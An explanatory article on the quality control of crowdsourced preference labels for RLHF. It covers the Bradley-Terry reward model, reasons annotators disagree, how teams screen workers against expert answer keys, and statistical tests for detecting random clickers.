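# Quality control of crowdsourced preference labels: detecting random clickers and the risk of filtering toward expert agreement

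## How preference labels are collected and how they go wrong

A preference label is one person's recorded choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt. AI developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these labels and train language models on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use it because people can recognise qualities such as helpfulness or clarity, but nobody can write a formula for them. Lambert adds, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

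Most of the labels come from workers outside the research team whom a developer pays to compare responses. Some workers read both responses closely, while others click through as fast as the website allows. The label looks the same either way, so developers have to measure the workers and decide whose labels to keep. This is harder than catching cheats, because a careful worker may also disagree with the people doing the measuring.

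### From one comparison to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the whole procedure in unusual detail. The OpenAI team wanted a model that writes good short summaries of Reddit posts. In one example post, a 20-year-old man is going on a first date at the beach the next day and wants tips. In a summary written by a person, he is terrified and asks what to bring. In one written by a model, he is a bit nervous and mentions the cycle ride to the beach.

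The team had workers first read each summary without the post and write down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once you know the story. Workers then compared the two summaries against the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The training formula uses only which summary the worker preferred, not how confident they were. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons and usually collected only one label for each.

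The team then trained a reward model, a model that learns from preference labels to score responses. They took a language model that could already summarise, added an output that produces a single number, and adjusted the model until the summaries that workers preferred tended to get higher numbers. Finally, they used the reward model to score the summarising model's output and trained the summarising model to get higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original way of writing. The score in this last stage comes from the reward model alone, so any flaw the reward model has picked up from the labels can pass into the finished system.

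People preferred summaries from a model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to people's choices. The usual rule dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it as the common way to model preference data. If response A has reward r_A and response B has reward r_B, then:

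P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. This function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every reward would change no prediction. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

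Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to that choice. If the current reward gap is 1 in A's favour, a label for A has a loss of 0.31 and a label for B has a loss of 1.31. Each label pushes the gap up or down with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 for a label that agrees with the model and 0.73 for one that contradicts it. A contradicting label therefore pushes nearly three times as hard, whether it comes from a perceptive worker or a bored one.

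If 73 of 100 people choose A over B, the fitted score for A is about 1 higher than the score for B. The calculation does not include the other 27 people's reasons for choosing B. The formula assumes that everybody shares a single scale of quality, and it treats minority choices as chance variation around that scale.

### Where people still do the comparing

AI models now provide many of the preference labels that people used to provide. Lambert dates the change to GPT-4-class models, which could judge responses far more consistently than earlier models. Their labels also cost far less than human ones. A program can often pick the better response by itself when the task is mathematics or an instruction with a checkable constraint. Academic comparisons find that AI-generated preference labels do about as well as human ones, but according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still guard their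 human preference data as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those companies knows what proportion of their labels comes from people and what proportion from AI.

Google's and Anthropic's own documents confirm that human comparison continues. Google's summary of its training data (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. In a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company terms, the technical report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 says that workers on outside platforms help through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 mentions preference data and user feedback but does not give the human share.

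Developers usually buy the labels from specialist vendors. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than the late ones. Ordinary users also supply labels. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studied this practice as a source of training data. Users know what they wanted from their question but have no particular reason to choose carefully.

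### Why two people choose differently

Carelessness is the most familiar cause of bad labels. The worker means to judge but skims, misreads or gets tired. Buyers can cause this. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelancer on a contract for a leading AI laboratory says the client cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for work that ran over. This is only one person's account, but the incentive to rush is clear. Stiennon and colleagues instead paid workers by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished.

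A worker who takes a shortcut follows a rule instead of reading the responses, such as picking the left one, the longer one, or the one with headings. Shortcuts can be unintentional. For example, Lambert lists a "prefix bias", in which the opening of a response has an outsized effect on the choice.

Some comparisons are hard. The OpenAI researchers compared summaries themselves, and two of them agreed about 65% of the time on the most difficult pairs and about 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts low agreement when two responses have similar rewards. At a reward gap of 0.2, a careful person picks the better response 55% of the time, so two careful people choosing independently agree on 50.5% of comparisons, compared with 50% if both choose at random. Even at a gap of 1, the expected agreement is only 61%.

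Annotators also disagree because their judgements really differ. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The team read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, in 38% and 44% of cases, followed by causes such as formatting and ambiguous prompts. Factual mistakes and other faults in the responses accounted for 14% and 24%. The team concluded that most disagreement reflects individual taste.

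That conclusion probably claims too much. The listed causes describe the responses and don't include worker inattention, so a careless click on a pair that differs in length looks like a disagreement about length. The study does show that reasonable people had something to disagree about in most of these pairs, which is evidence against treating every minority label as a mistake.

Stronger evidence for real differences comes from model responses that researchers picked by hand to differ in values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, showed such responses to 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied widely within every country. In their example, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith while others want a secular one, and they would still disagree however carefully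 they read the replies.

Even workers who read carefully may not have a firm preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever was in front of them. The paper also points out that one worker may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Better instructions might resolve this disagreement, since it is about what the question means. The paper accepts that judgments about plain differences in quality usually do rest on stable preferences, and its concerns apply mostly to value-laden or ambiguous comparisons.

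An invented comparison shows how little of this reaches the dataset. A user asks whether rice left out overnight is safe to eat. Response A, shown on the left, says in two sentences to throw it away because reheating will not make it safe. Response B, shown on the right, gives the same advice and adds three paragraphs on the bacteria involved and how to store rice. The expert, whose answers serve as the standard, prefers A for its directness, but four workers choose B.

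| Source of the choice | What the worker did | Recorded label | Likely choice if the pair came back with the sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Glanced at both and went by an impression | B | A or B |
| Shortcut | Clicked the right-hand response, as always | B | A |
| Near-tie | Read both, saw little between them, settled on one | B | A or B |
| Difference of judgement | Read both and thinks people should learn why the rice is unsafe | B | B |

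Four workers can choose the same response for different reasons, and the dataset will record four identical labels. One worker clicks carelessly, one always picks the response on the same side, one is undecided, and one prefers the chosen response. Repeating the comparison with the sides swapped would expose the worker who always picks the same side, but it would not distinguish the careless worker from the undecided one. It would also not distinguish a worker who always picks the longer response from one who prefers that response on its merits.

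The kind of shortcut also affects what the reward model learns. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. A reward model scores each response separately, with no information about which side of the screen it appeared on. If the developer shuffles the sides, a worker's habit of choosing the response on the right therefore adds only noise. Length, however, is a property of the response itself, so if many workers always choose the longer response, the model will learn to reward long answers.

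### Types of worker

Quality control mostly targets annotators rather than individual labels, because a single label provides so little information. The types below describe how an annotator behaves over a series of comparisons, and the same person can change type within an afternoon.

A random clicker chooses without regard to the content of the responses. A fixed-answer spammer follows one rule that ignores content, such as always choosing the left response or always giving the same rating. Fixed-answer spamming shows up as a lopsided tally of answers. Random clicking doesn't, and *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) rates it the harder of the two to detect, so it needs its own statistical tests.

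Cai and Li model carelessness with one number per worker, an attentiveness η that runs from 0 for a random clicker to 1 for a fully attentive worker. If a share p of the population would prefer response A, the worker chooses A with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2). This probability is 1/2 at η = 0 and p at η = 1. Carelessness of this kind weakens the population's preference in the labels but doesn't reverse it. For example, if p is 80% and η is 0.5, the worker chooses A 65% of the time.

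Some workers paste the comparison into a chatbot and record its answer. Direct figures for preference labels are missing, but studies of written answers suggest how common this may be. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey with open-ended questions in the summer of 2025. The share of participants whose answers showed signs of AI writing ranged from under 10% on the recruitment platform Prolific to over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, although all participants had approval ratings above 98%. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers, including 100 who had collected free text from crowds. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and they most often cited writing style and suspicious speed as signs, but a preference label is only a click and has no writing style to check. The label may still be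 sensible, but the developer has unknowingly paid a worker for a chatbot's answer.

A dissenting worker is careful, but their considered judgements differ from those of most workers or of the experts. Cai and Li's formula doesn't account for such workers, because it measures everyone against a single population-wide p. Comparing workers with an expert can also fail to distinguish dissenting workers from careless ones. Suppose a dissenting worker prefers fuller answers and therefore disagrees with the expert on 30% of comparisons, while a careless worker clicks at random on 60% of comparisons and matches the expert on the rest. Half of the random clicks will match the expert's choice by chance, so both workers agree with the expert 70% of the time.

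## Deciding whose judgement counts and screening workers

If a developer knew which of the two workers with a 70% agreement rate was careless and which preferred fuller answers, the developer could remove the careless one. Whether to keep the other depends on what the labels should record. The developer has to decide that before screening workers, because a screening test needs an answer key, and writing the key involves choosing whose answers are right.

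The answer key can change within a single project. When OpenAI collected training labels for its InstructGPT models, it told workers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A worker who prefers a cautious reply to a useful but risky one would often be wrong under the first instruction and right under the second.

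Removing raters can also change what a dataset appears to show. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A developer needs a standard to judge whether such changes improved or worsened the labels, and choosing it after filtering makes it possible to pick whichever standard favours the filter.

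### Three roles for a worker

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Coyne distinguishes three roles that developers give to workers, usually without saying so: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, the worker stands in for the developers on comparisons the developers have no time to make, so the right answer is whatever the developers would have chosen. The developers can overrule a worker just because they disagree, and they can drop one who disagrees too often. In the rice example, all four workers who chose the longer reply were wrong by this standard, including the one who read both replies and had a reason for choosing it.

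A worker can also supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a reply gives the correct dose of a drug. A developer may exclude workers who aren't competent to judge such facts, but disagreeing with the developer doesn't prove incompetence. A pharmacist who contradicts a machine learning researcher about a dose is probably right, so the answer key has to come from somebody who knows the subject. The two rice replies can't be used to test workers' knowledge because they give the same advice, but a pair in which one reply recommended reheating the rice could be.

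Coyne's second kind of evidence is about what a community believes or prefers. Workers who provide it resemble poll respondents, and dropping respondents for unusual answers would distort the results. Coyne therefore advises against judging these workers by how closely their answers match the developers' or one another's.

Under the authority model, a label counts because of who gave it. Coyne compares such workers to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer. Removing a worker for dissent would then be like expelling a legislator for voting the wrong way. The workers need to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer has to commit in advance to accepting their decisions.

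Developers can remove random clickers under any of these roles, because random clicks express no judgement. But the role determines which ways of detecting them are fair. Comparing workers' answers with the developers' own is fair under extension, but under authority it penalises workers for their opinions as well as for carelessness.

Very few developers could claim that their labelling workers have authority. A few dozen contractors from a freelancing site are not a representative sample, and Coyne notes that developers seldom explicitly consent to be bound by the workers' judgements. The more common problem is that developers describe the workers as independent judges but select them for agreement with the company. Coyne warns that this can appear to shift responsibility for the model's behaviour onto the workers, even though the developer has kept control.

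One comparison can involve several roles. Coyne would leave tone mostly to the developers, offensiveness to evidence about community standards, medication doses to factual evidence, and the model's stance on political controversies to a representative body. Coyne proposes collecting separate labels for each quality, with workers chosen to suit it. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts, as Coyne acknowledges. A developer who recorded only one overall choice per pair cannot recover separate labels from it later.

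### Screening for agreement with the researchers

OpenAI's early projects mostly used workers to apply the researchers' own judgement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues sent the labelling company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves. Agreement was low, which made it hard for Scale to check its own workers. The workers liked summaries that copied sentences from the original text, and the finished model copied heavily. The workers considered its summaries good, but the researchers considered them fairly poor.

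Stiennon and colleagues tried to close that gap. Their stated standard was that the summaries should be as good as possible "according to our judgments". They first made many comparisons themselves, then hired a few workers, discussed their disagreements with them and wrote the instructions for everyone else.

New workers did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, the website immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept workers who met minimum standards for speed and rate of agreement with the researchers. It then stayed in close contact with them through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls about disagreements. It fired the lowest performers as the project went on.

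On one set of comparisons, the workers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%, ±4 points). The team both taught workers and dropped those who failed, so it is impossible to say how much each step contributed to the workers' agreement with the researchers.

Ouyang and colleagues had a broader task. Their prompts were requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's system, and some were about sensitive subjects. They wanted workers who would notice harmful content and understand how it might affect different groups, so they gave candidates four tests:

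- Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, and the team compared their marks with its own.
- They ranked several model responses to the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers' answers.
- They wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The team aimed for 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third, but it treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively. The fourth test was partly a substitute for selecting by background, which the team said it could not legally do. About 40 contractors worked on the project.

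Coyne sees a minor conflict in this procedure. The team wanted people who could recognise harms to many groups, but it scored them against its own judgement of what was sensitive. A candidate who spotted an insult the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it.

The project also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without any screening, to check whether other people liked the model too. These workers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened workers. Workers can therefore agree with one another at a high rate without having passed an agreement test. The comparison doesn't show that screening did harm, since the team did not set up the two groups as a test of screening.

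Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used a shorter procedure in *AlpacaFarm*. The Stanford team needed real preference labels to check its simulator of human feedback. Five student authors labelled a shared set of response pairs, and the team took 25 on which a majority of them agreed. Three votes to two would satisfy that rule, so some answers may have been disputable. Of 34 candidates from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the team kept the 16 who agreed with the student authors on more than 70% of the questions, which means at least 18 of the 25. An appendix instead describes them as the 16 highest scorers. Both rules picked the same people here, but they would differ in a pool where most candidates were guessing, because taking the top 16 would still fill every place.

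Passing the test did not guarantee good work later. One of the 16 workers agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, far below the others, and the team removed that worker and their labels. A worker's choice matched the majority choice of three other workers 66% of the time.

### Choosing workers by their writing

Anthropic took a different approach in an early project, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Workers held conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The team mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Coyne classes this as evidence, since the team relied on the workers' own understanding and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd".

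The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge replies better. Writing was also easier to check than labels. They invited US workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, then reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific, who had produced about 80% of the data. They read samples of these workers' conversations for sophistication and variety, and chose whom to keep working with. They vetted freelancers from Upwork in a similarly light way. They banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter anyone based on agreement.

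Later the researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, when chance agreement is 50%. Agreement in the summarisation project was 77%, but the tasks were very different. That project used short summaries and detailed instructions, while this one used open-ended conversation and almost no instructions. The researchers also suspected that the 320 comparisons were unusually difficult, because their reward models scored several points lower on them than on the full test set.

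The labels can still be useful despite the low figure, since the largest reward model trained on them agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. But these results don't show that good writers make good judges, because the team did not compare them with workers chosen in another way. Good writing also doesn't show that someone will check facts, as these workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work.

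### Workers who agree with one another but perhaps not with experts

Zhang, Mille and colleagues tested a much stricter screen in *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022). To find Mechanical Turk workers who could rate summaries reliably, they admitted only people in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. They then screened the 200 candidates with two tasks.

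The first task began with training. Candidates read definitions and examples of six qualities, such as grammar and faithfulness to the article, and explained the instructions in their own words. They then rated three summaries on all six qualities, and the team compared their ratings with its own. The last summary included a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, which 62 candidates missed despite their near-perfect approval rates. Eight people matched every expert rating and 18 came close, so 26 went on to the second task.

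That task tested stamina by asking people to score 40 summaries in ten batches, which took about an hour. Twelve of the 26 people finished, and seven never started. The team passed everyone who finished, regardless of how they scored the summaries, including one person who had submitted most batches faster than a person could normally read the articles.

The team then gave the workers who passed a new task, rating how much information pairs of summaries shared. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Alpha was 0.53 among the eight who finished and 0.08 among 276 workers who had not gone through this screening, so the screening worked very well for consistency.

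On 50 sampled questions, the screened workers' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with the experts' scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true relationship could be anywhere from strongly negative to fairly strongly positive. GPT-4, a 2023 model, reached 0.83 on the same questions. The team concluded that its screen did not guarantee correct answers and that guaranteeing them would require further training for workers.

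People can agree because they all see the same thing or because they share the same misunderstanding. A group that always favoured the longer summary would agree with each other very well. If a developer wants workers to extend the experts' judgement, it has to measure their agreement with the experts directly, on enough questions for a usable estimate.

### Recent entry tests

Agreement with experts is still a common entry requirement. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models whose developers began collecting preference labels in September 2024. They chose outside workers from 70 applicants based on how consistent their answers were with the experts', how clearly they justified them and how well they knew the subject. Before starting live work, each worker also had to reach the project's threshold for agreement with the expert labels. Asking for justifications can help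 developers recognise workers who have thoughtful reasons for disagreeing with the experts.

*HPSv3* (2025) collected preferences between images. To screen workers, the team had 20 professional artists label 600 pairs, and the artists agreed 80% of the time. Each candidate judged 20 of these pairs and had to match the artists' choices on at least 16. In the main task, the team set no fixed standard, reasoning that taste is subjective, and collected 9 to 19 opinions on each pair. That reasoning fits poorly with the screening test, which had already removed many people whose taste differed from the artists'.

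The five-country study *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* aimed to record differences in values, and its screening suits that aim better because a worker with unusual values could pass it by paying attention. Zhang and colleagues put workers through a training phase with attention tests, where they had to explain every choice in writing, and removed anyone who failed two or more tests. They organised workers into groups of 500 from one country and language, and no group could start the main task until it had passed at least 85% of its tests.

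The largest companies disclose less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of published development practices, reports that Meta's Llama 2 paper mentions tests of reading, writing, understanding of the guidelines, and agreement with Meta's criteria for quality and sensitive topics. Those tests applied to people who wrote example answers, and the survey could not establish whether they also applied to people who gave preference labels. It found nothing on the subject in Meta's later work.

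### What to test and how strictly

A developer who only wants to screen out workers who don't read the responses can use easy questions. Careful workers will get them right whatever their tastes, and random clickers will get about half wrong. Close comparisons between two decent responses test whether the candidate shares the developer's taste, which is useful under extension but harmful in a study of what the public prefers. Under factual evidence, the questions should be difficult ones about the subject, and a specialist should check the answers.

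The rate at which experts agree with each other is a sensible upper limit for the pass mark. The researchers in Stiennon et al. agreed with one another 73% of the time, so a rule requiring 80% agreement with one of them on similar comparisons would probably have rejected the others.

Short tests also reject good candidates by bad luck. The table gives the chance of passing for candidates with different underlying agreement rates, assuming that all questions are equally difficult and that a mistake on one does not affect the next.

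| Candidate's true agreement with the answer key | Passes with 18 of 25 (*AlpacaFarm*) | Passes with 16 of 20 (*HPSv3*) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random clicker) | 2% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 15% | 5% |
| 70% | 51% | 24% |
| 80% | 89% | 63% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 96% |

Both tests stop nearly all random clickers. The stricter one also turns away more than a third of candidates who would match the key on 80% of comparisons in the long run, which matters less if the developer can easily find replacements. The *Needle in a Haystack* team spent $514 to find 12 workers, or about $43 each. That is a small cost per label if each worker labels thousands of pairs, but not if each labels 50.

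A second attempt with new questions lets many capable candidates who failed by chance pass. On the 25-question test, it raises the chance of passing at least once from 89% to 99% for a candidate who answers 80% of questions correctly on average, but only from 2% to 4% for a random clicker. Training between attempts makes sense for candidates who misread the instructions, which their written reasons for a few choices will usually reveal. Training is unlikely to help someone who gives no coherent reasons.

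Unlike rejection, training can change a worker's answers without changing their opinion. Workers who see the researchers' choice after each comparison learn to predict those choices, including the researchers' quirks, which is one way labels overfit to the experts. Stiennon and colleagues wanted workers who could predict the researchers' choices. A developer that wants independent judgements can still correct factual errors and misunderstandings of the task, but should keep its own opinions on matters of taste out of the training.

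## Finding random clickers by their agreement rate

A worker who passes an entry test can start clicking at random a week later, so developers keep comparing workers' choices with a standard during the real work. Stiennon and colleagues took 10–20% of each worker's questions from a shared pool that other workers also answered. The researchers occasionally did the comparisons too, to measure how often each worker agreed with them.

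A worker who picks randomly between two responses will match the expert on about 50% of comparisons, whichever one the expert chose. The rate is therefore the same for easy and hard pairs, and when the expert is wrong. If workers can also answer "about the same", a person clicking evenly on the three options matches the expert a third of the time. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent.

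A fixed-answer spammer who always chooses the left response agrees with the expert 80% of the time if the expert's choice is on the left in 80% of the answer key. Developers can prevent this by shuffling the sides so that about half of the key's answers fall on each. The spammer's agreement rate is then about 50%, so the test for random clickers works for this kind of spammer too.

### What the agreement rate measures

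Since a coin toss already scores 50%, an agreement rate of 73% is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa, a common measure named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at the chance level and 1 when agreement is complete. In the summarisation project, the workers' estimated agreement with the researchers averaged 73% (±3 points) across the training data. If answers were balanced, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.46.

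Unbalanced answers change kappa, because it estimates chance agreement from how often each person gives each answer. If the worker and the expert both choose the left response 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of comparisons by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The same 73% agreement then gives a kappa of only 0.16.

Neither number is the worker's accuracy, because the expert makes mistakes too. Suppose the worker gives the correct answer with probability a and the expert with probability b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

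P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A worker who is right 80% of the time agrees with an expert who is right 90% of the time on 74% of comparisons. If the expert is right only 75% of the time, agreement falls to 65%, even though the worker's accuracy is the same. A random clicker is right 50% of the time and agrees with the expert on 50% of comparisons, however accurate the expert is.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use a version that includes carelessness. If an attentive worker would choose response A with probability p, and the expert would choose it with probability p_e, then:

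P(agree) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2)

Here η is again the worker's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. At η = 1 this is the same formula as before, with p and p_e in place of a and b. Close comparisons make poor tests because when p is near 1/2, the expression stays near 1/2 however attentive the worker is.

Both formulas assume that the worker and the expert choose independently on each comparison. If the worker and the expert both favour longer responses, for example, they will agree more often than the formulas predict.

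Using average accuracies can cause an error in the same direction. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that both people always get them right, and each person is right 60% of the time on the other half. Each person's average accuracy is 80%, so the formula predicts 68% agreement. They actually agree on all the easy pairs and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. A developer therefore can't convert one agreement rate into an accuracy without further assumptions. Models that estimate every worker's reliability together also need such assumptions.

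### Where to set the cutoff

Suppose careful workers agree with the standard on 65% of comparisons, a realistic figure for difficult pairs. The developer tests everyone on 50 comparisons and flags anyone with 28 or fewer matches. On average, a random clicker gets 25 matches and a careful worker gets 32.5, but chance can shift either count by several matches. Based on the binomial distribution, this rule flags about 84% of random clickers and about 12% of careful workers.

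Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that if the developer knows how strongly careful workers tend to agree with the expert, no other test based only on matches with the expert does better than a cutoff of this kind. The weakness of the 50-comparison test is therefore that it is too short. A worker with exactly 28 matches has an observed rate of 56%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 70%, which includes both the clicker's 50% and the careful worker's 65%.

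The test looks even worse given how rare clickers are. If 5% of workers are clickers, a pool of 1,000 contains 50 clickers and 950 careful workers. The table compares how the short test and a longer one perform on this pool.

| | 50 comparisons, flag 28 matches or fewer | 200 comparisons, flag 115 matches or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging a clicker | 84% | 99% |
| Chance of flagging a careful worker | 12% | 1.7% |
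| Clickers flagged | 42 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Careful workers flagged | 114 of 950 | 16 of 950 |
| Share of flagged workers who are clickers | 27% | about 75% |

A developer who fired everyone the short test flagged would lose nearly three careful workers for every clicker. This ratio depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of the pool are clickers. If 30% were clickers, as might happen on a badly run open platform, about three-quarters of the workers the test flagged would be clickers.

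Testing 1,000 people on 200 comparisons each takes 200,000 labels. The developer could use fewer labels by retesting only the 156 workers flagged by the short test. Each would get a new set of 115 comparisons, with a cutoff that misclassifies about 5% of clickers and about 5% of careful workers. About 40 clickers and 6 careful workers would fail both tests. This takes 68,000 labels in total, but lets 10 clickers through instead of one.

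Retesting helps workers who failed by bad luck, but not careful workers whose judgement differs from the expert's. A worker who agrees with the expert 55% of the time in the long run has about a 78% chance of failing the 200-comparison test. A longer test would fail such workers even more often, so the developer still has to read some of their choices before deciding what the low score means.

Some operators set a very strict cutoff to avoid false accusations. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a public site where people vote on AI-generated 3D objects. The site compares each voter with the community consensus and flags a voter only if a deviation that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 cases. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts. The usual threshold of one in 20 would be expected to wrongly flag about 400 of that many ordinary voters.

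The site counts unflagged users as authentic, but a random clicker can go unflagged. If ordinary voters agreed with the consensus 65% of the time, a typical random clicker would have to cast about 180 votes before crossing such a strict threshold, and many would leave the site long before that.

### How many comparisons are enough

The difference between a clicker's expected matches and a careful worker's grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, n. The variation due to luck grows only with the square root of n, so a long enough test separates the two. If careful workers agree with the standard at a rate q, and the developer accepts a 5% error rate in each direction, the approximate length is:

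n = [1.645 × (0.5 + √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]²

The formula uses 1.645 because 5% of cases in a normal distribution fall more than that many standard deviations to one side of the average. The terms in the inner brackets measure the chance variation in agreement for a random clicker and for a careful worker. The formula gives about 265 comparisons at 60% agreement, about 115 at 65%, and about 46 at 73%.

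An expert has to answer these comparisons as well. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, graduate students rechecked 160 votes for each of two pairs of models. They took three to five minutes per comparison because they checked facts with a search engine. At that speed, 115 comparisons would take an expert six to ten hours. That is manageable if every worker answers the same set, but much less so if the expert has to spend those hours again on a different set for each worker.

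Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) report in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that people who run annotation projects usually choose the size of their inspection samples without statistical justification and often make them too small.

Detecting people who click at random only some of the time takes far more comparisons. In the 65% example, a worker who reads half the pairs and clicks randomly on the rest would agree with the standard 57.5% of the time. Distinguishing that worker from a fully careful one takes about 450 comparisons, accepting a 5% error rate in each direction.

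Liu, Wang and colleagues studied this harder problem on four preference datasets. On three of them, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 checked labels to tell partly careless workers from fully attentive ones with reasonable confidence. The fourth needed far fewer because its pairs had clearer answers. Real tests will need more, since the ideal test was given the probability of each choice. The team points out that a company checking a few hundred labels per worker every week might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

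### Comparing workers on equally hard pairs

A random clicker's expected score is 50% on any set of pairs, but a careful worker's depends on how hard the pairs are. In the summarisation project, agreement between workers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient workers on the hardest comparisons (two summaries by the same trained model) to about 85% for the most proficient workers on the easiest (a model's summary and a human-written one). The range therefore reflects differences in both skill and difficulty.

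This matters whenever a developer uses one cutoff for everyone. Suppose the developer sets it using easy pairs, on which careful workers agree with the expert 80% of the time. Flagging anyone with 32 or fewer matches in 50 comparisons would then flag 98% of clickers and fewer than 1% of careful workers. But if another group of equally careful workers receives pairs on which the expected agreement is 65%, the same cutoff would flag half of them.

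The simplest solution is to give all workers the same test pairs, or to draw each worker's pairs at random from one pool. If workers specialise in different subjects, the developer can instead add up the matches expected from each kind of pair and compare the total with the worker's actual score. For example, a worker who labels 20 hard pairs with an expected agreement rate of 60% and 30 easy pairs with a rate of 80% should get about 36 matches.

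Difficulty can also change during a project. As a model improves, the worst responses disappear and more comparisons are between two decent ones. Workers' agreement rates will tend to fall even if everyone works as carefully as before. A developer who keeps the original cutoff will flag careful workers more often in later batches.

### Planted questions

A planted question is a comparison with a clear answer that the developer already knows, mixed in with real work. For example, one reply might answer the user's question correctly while the other answers a different question. Careful workers rarely get these wrong, and no expert has to check each worker's labels.

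Planted questions with clear answers make the test much shorter. If careful workers get 90% of them right, flagging anyone with nine or fewer correct answers out of 13 catches 95% of clickers and wrongly flags about 3% of careful workers. The same error rates would take more than 100 ordinary comparisons at 65% agreement. If 5% of workers are clickers, though, about 40% of the people flagged will still be careful workers.

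Planted questions, like easy questions in an entry test, mainly show whether a labeler is reading. They can't be used to check labels from ordinary chatbot users because, as Cai and Li note, the company doesn't control what those users ask.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of planted questions should be about the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker who labels 400 pairs would see 20 planted questions, and one who labels 10,000 would see 100. The rule applies when the developer estimates a worker's quality from the planted questions alone.

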